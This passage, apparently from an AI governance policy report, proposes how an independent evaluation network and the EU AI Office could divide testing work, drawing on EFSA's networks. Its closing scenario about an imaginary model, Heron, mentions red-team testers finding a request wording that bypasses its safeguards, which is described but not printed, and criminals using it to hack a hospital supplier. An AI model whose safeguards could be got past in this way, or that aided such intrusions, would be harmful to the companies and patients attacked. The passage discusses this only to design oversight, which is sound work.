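The network should not need to ask the Office for money each time it wants to repeat one of the Office's tests. The protected reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose would remove that need, because neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

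The network is more likely to duplicate the Scientific Panel's work than the AI Office's, because the network and the Panel would both include many academics and help develop evaluation methods. It would be sensible for the Panel to work on questions the Office must answer soon, and for the network to take on research that lasts for years. Any experts who belong to both should abstain when the Panel votes on a warning from the network, because they would be judging their own work.

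According to the European Commission, the Panel's chair and a co-chair of the Advisory Forum discussed "synergies" between their bodies and the AI Board at the Board's November meeting. A network would have to fit into whatever arrangement the three bodies reach.

### How the European Food Safety Authority shares out its work

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has worked with outside scientific organisations since the early 2000s. It assesses risks in food, and the Commission and national governments decide what to do about them.

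Member states, Iceland and Norway choose which organisations may join EFSA's official list of partners. EFSA's *Competent organisations in Member States* explains that candidates must work in EFSA's field and meet criteria that include independence and scientific expertise. A national contact point helps check them, and EFSA's Management Board approves additions at its quarterly meetings. In the minutes of its June 2026 meeting, EFSA (2026) counted 361 organisations, including universities, research institutes and government laboratories.

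These organisations collect data, look for emerging risks and do preparatory work for EFSA's scientific opinions. EFSA pays for some of this work through grants and procurement contracts. Only listed organisations can apply for grants, alone or as a group, though they may subcontract minor tasks to others. Procurement contracts are open to any bidder with access to the EU market (EFSA, 2023).

EFSA spent more than €35 million on grants and procurement in 2025, partly to speed up its risk assessments. EFSA (2026) reports that it closed 610 scientific questions that year, up from 550 in 2024, and gives outsourcing as one reason. But new members of its expert panels had also settled in. The average since 2020 was 611 a year, so the increase is clearer evidence of a recovery than of a gain from outsourcing.

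EFSA also runs networks in which national representatives exchange information. The most relevant to AI is the Emerging Risks Exchange Network. Members present possible dangers at its meetings in short briefing notes, and the group classifies each as an emerging risk, not an emerging risk, or in need of more information. Food Safety News' *Four emerging risks identified in EFSA report* (2026) reports that in 2025 EFSA considered 55 topics, analysed 43 of them in depth, and identified four emerging risks, including the illegal use of a substance that makes fish look fresh.

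The meetings cost EFSA very little. Ashe, Astuto and colleagues (2026), in *Report of activities of EFSA Networks for the year 2025*, put the cost of the emerging risks network's two meetings at €14,136, with 122 attendances. EFSA's network budgets mainly cover travel, so the participants' employers pay most of the total cost. An AI network that relied on small charities could not pass its costs on to them in this way.

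*Study on the evaluation of the EFSA networks* (Christodoulou, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is an outside review of 22 networks and subgroups from 2021 to 2023. It was positive overall and found that the groups had improved EFSA's work and its collaboration with member states. The most common weakness was that many members were less active than intended, partly because of how countries nominated them and partly because some countries lacked money or experts. EFSA commissioned the review, and much of the evidence came from EFSA's own coordinators and from the 426 people who answered a survey sent to more than 1,400. People who found the networks useful were probably more likely to reply.

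Reviews of the wider system found more strain. In an outside evaluation published by EFSA (2018), the reviewers urged the agency to address "structural risks" to the way it produces scientific advice and to keep a wide pool of experts. The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report* of 2019 called the EU's approach to chemicals in food sound but overstretched, because the Commission and member states could not carry it out fully. Duplication also remains a concern. At the June 2026 board meeting, the French representative asked for EFSA, national agencies and policymakers to coordinate earlier, before anyone formally assigns new work.

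According to EFSA's *35th Emerging Risks Exchange Network meeting* (2026), network members made no additional recommendations on one topic because EFSA already had a mandate to assess it, but they kept monitoring the topic. This avoids repetition and saves time in a network whose purpose is to help EFSA. It would be a poor rule for an AI network, because the AI Office could keep outsiders away from a subject by opening a file on it.

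In October 2025, members of the food network discussed using live polls to classify risks. EFSA's *34th Emerging Risks Exchange Network meeting* (2026) reports that they warned the results could be biased if people saw them before voting had finished, and suggested filling in the survey before the meeting. An AI Office and a network would have the same problem if they compared test results too early.

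EFSA's experience is good evidence that a public agency can divide scientific work among hundreds of organisations. It is much weaker evidence that the work can be independent, because governments choose the organisations and the network members, and EFSA pays for much of the work. An AI network could copy EFSA's public list and clear division of tasks, but it should choose its own members and limit how much it earns from the AI Office.

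### Five tools of cooperation

A written agreement should set out the division of work, including who speaks in an emergency, how long either body can ask the other to delay publication, and that neither may edit the other's findings. A 30-day limit on delays would usually give a company time to fix a security flaw. *EFSA Networks Evaluation Report* (Kriz, 2024) describes a rule the agreement could copy, under which EFSA evaluates each network at least every three years and its board decides whether to continue it. After the latest evaluation, EFSA split one network in two and turned another into a subgroup. But the AI Office should not be able to end the agreement alone, because it could then do so after a critical report.

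**A shared register of planned tests** would prevent most accidental duplication. Each entry would list the model, the claim under test, the method, the data source and the expected date. A team whose plan matched an existing entry on method, staff and data would have to explain why it wanted to go ahead. The register should not contain test questions, and companies should not see entries for surprise tests. The Office could comment on the network's plans within ten working days, but it should not be able to veto them, because that would give it control of the network's agenda.

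**A secure exchange of confidential results** would let the network send sealed reports to the Office. The Office could send less back, because EU law restricts what it may do with companies' secrets. If the network received a company's secret and later discovered the same fact through its own work, the company could accuse it of a leak. The network should therefore deposit a dated, sealed copy of its findings before it opens anything from the Office.

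Too much secrecy can also damage public trust. The law firm William Fry, summarising an official review of EU food law, reported that strict confidentiality rules had led the public to see EFSA as not transparent or independent enough. The network should publish a list of the exchanges, even if it cannot publish their contents.

**Staff exchanges** are the greatest threat to independence among these tools. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the EU and British bodies jointly pay researchers to rotate between their offices, which would build expertise and personal contacts. But through such contacts, the network's testers might start to hope for a permanent job at the Office or come to share its blind spots. Only engineers who build shared tools should take part, for about six months, and their own employer should keep paying them. They should not review the host's work for a year afterwards.

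**A fixed calendar** carries the least risk. The network could publish its forecasts in January, in time for the AI Board's next meeting, which the European Commission expects in early March. Every quarter, testers from the network and the Office could write their conclusions separately, then meet to compare results. The calendar would be harmful only if the network had to wait for a meeting before issuing a warning.

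### The path of an imaginary model

Suppose a European developer plans to release a model called Heron in May. Its training passes the AI Act's computing threshold, so the developer notifies the AI Office. The developer also hires an evaluator, who gives Heron 40 short hacking tasks, and Heron solves four of them.

The network has seen this test in the register, so it runs a different one. Under its own contract with the developer, it lets Heron attack a simulated company network for up to three days at a time, with the safeguards off. It also brings in two bank security engineers. Heron breaks in on 9 of 30 attempts.

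The 10% and 30% success rates do not contradict each other, because the tasks were different. The AI Office reads both full reports and asks the developer how well the safeguards work. The developer shows that the safeguards blocked 98% of harmful requests in its own tests. Officials decide not to intervene, and Heron goes on sale. The AI Act does not require developers to get the Office's permission to release a model.

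The network and the Office first disagree publicly that week. The network reports that without its safeguards, Heron can break into a small company's systems, and that nobody outside the developer has tested those safeguards against a patient attacker. The Office says the remaining risk is acceptable. Both accept the same test results but differ over how much uncertainty to tolerate. That decision belongs to the Office, and the network should say so when journalists ask whether it wants a ban.

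After the release, the network tests the public version every month. Its forecasters put the chance of a serious hacking incident involving Heron within a year at 15%. In June, its testers find a way to word requests that gets past the safeguards on one attempt in five. They tell the developer and the Office privately, and the developer fixes the flaw within a week. The network then publishes a short account that leaves out the wording.

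In September, criminals use Heron to break into a company that runs appointment systems for hospitals in three countries. Heron's developer reports the incident to the AI Office, while national cybersecurity authorities help the hospitals. For the first few days, only the Office and those authorities give instructions to the public. The Office also sends the developer a binding request for records of the criminals' sessions. The network has no right to see those records.

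The network can still contribute by repeating its June test on the September version. It finds that an update has reopened the flaw and sends this result to the Office and the Scientific Panel, where three members support a formal warning and a majority votes to send a qualified alert. Within the two-week deadline, the Office informs the AI Board and orders the developer to restrict Heron's hacking functions until the repair passes a new test. If the Office had refused, a duty to act or explain would have required it to give reasons.

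In November, the two bodies disagree again, this time about the facts. The Office reports that the criminals entered with a stolen password and that Heron saved them only a few hours. The network reports that the attack would probably have failed without Heron. The Office has the session records, whereas the network has only its tests and public evidence, so readers should give more weight to the Office's account of what the criminals did. But the Office decided in May that the risk was acceptable, so it has a reason to play down Heron's part.

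The network and the Office could settle the dispute by showing the records, under a confidentiality agreement, to a reviewer they both accept. The reviewer would publish a page on which account the records support. If the records show that Heron helped only after the criminals were inside, the network should correct its report as prominently as it published it. If they show that Heron found the way in, the Office should correct its own report.

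The Office then considers a fine, and the network takes no part. The developer can challenge the network's tests as evidence, and they would be easier to dismiss as campaigning if the network had demanded a particular penalty. The forecasters must also publish their own mistake. They had given the incident only a 15% chance, so their Brier score for that question is a poor 0.72.
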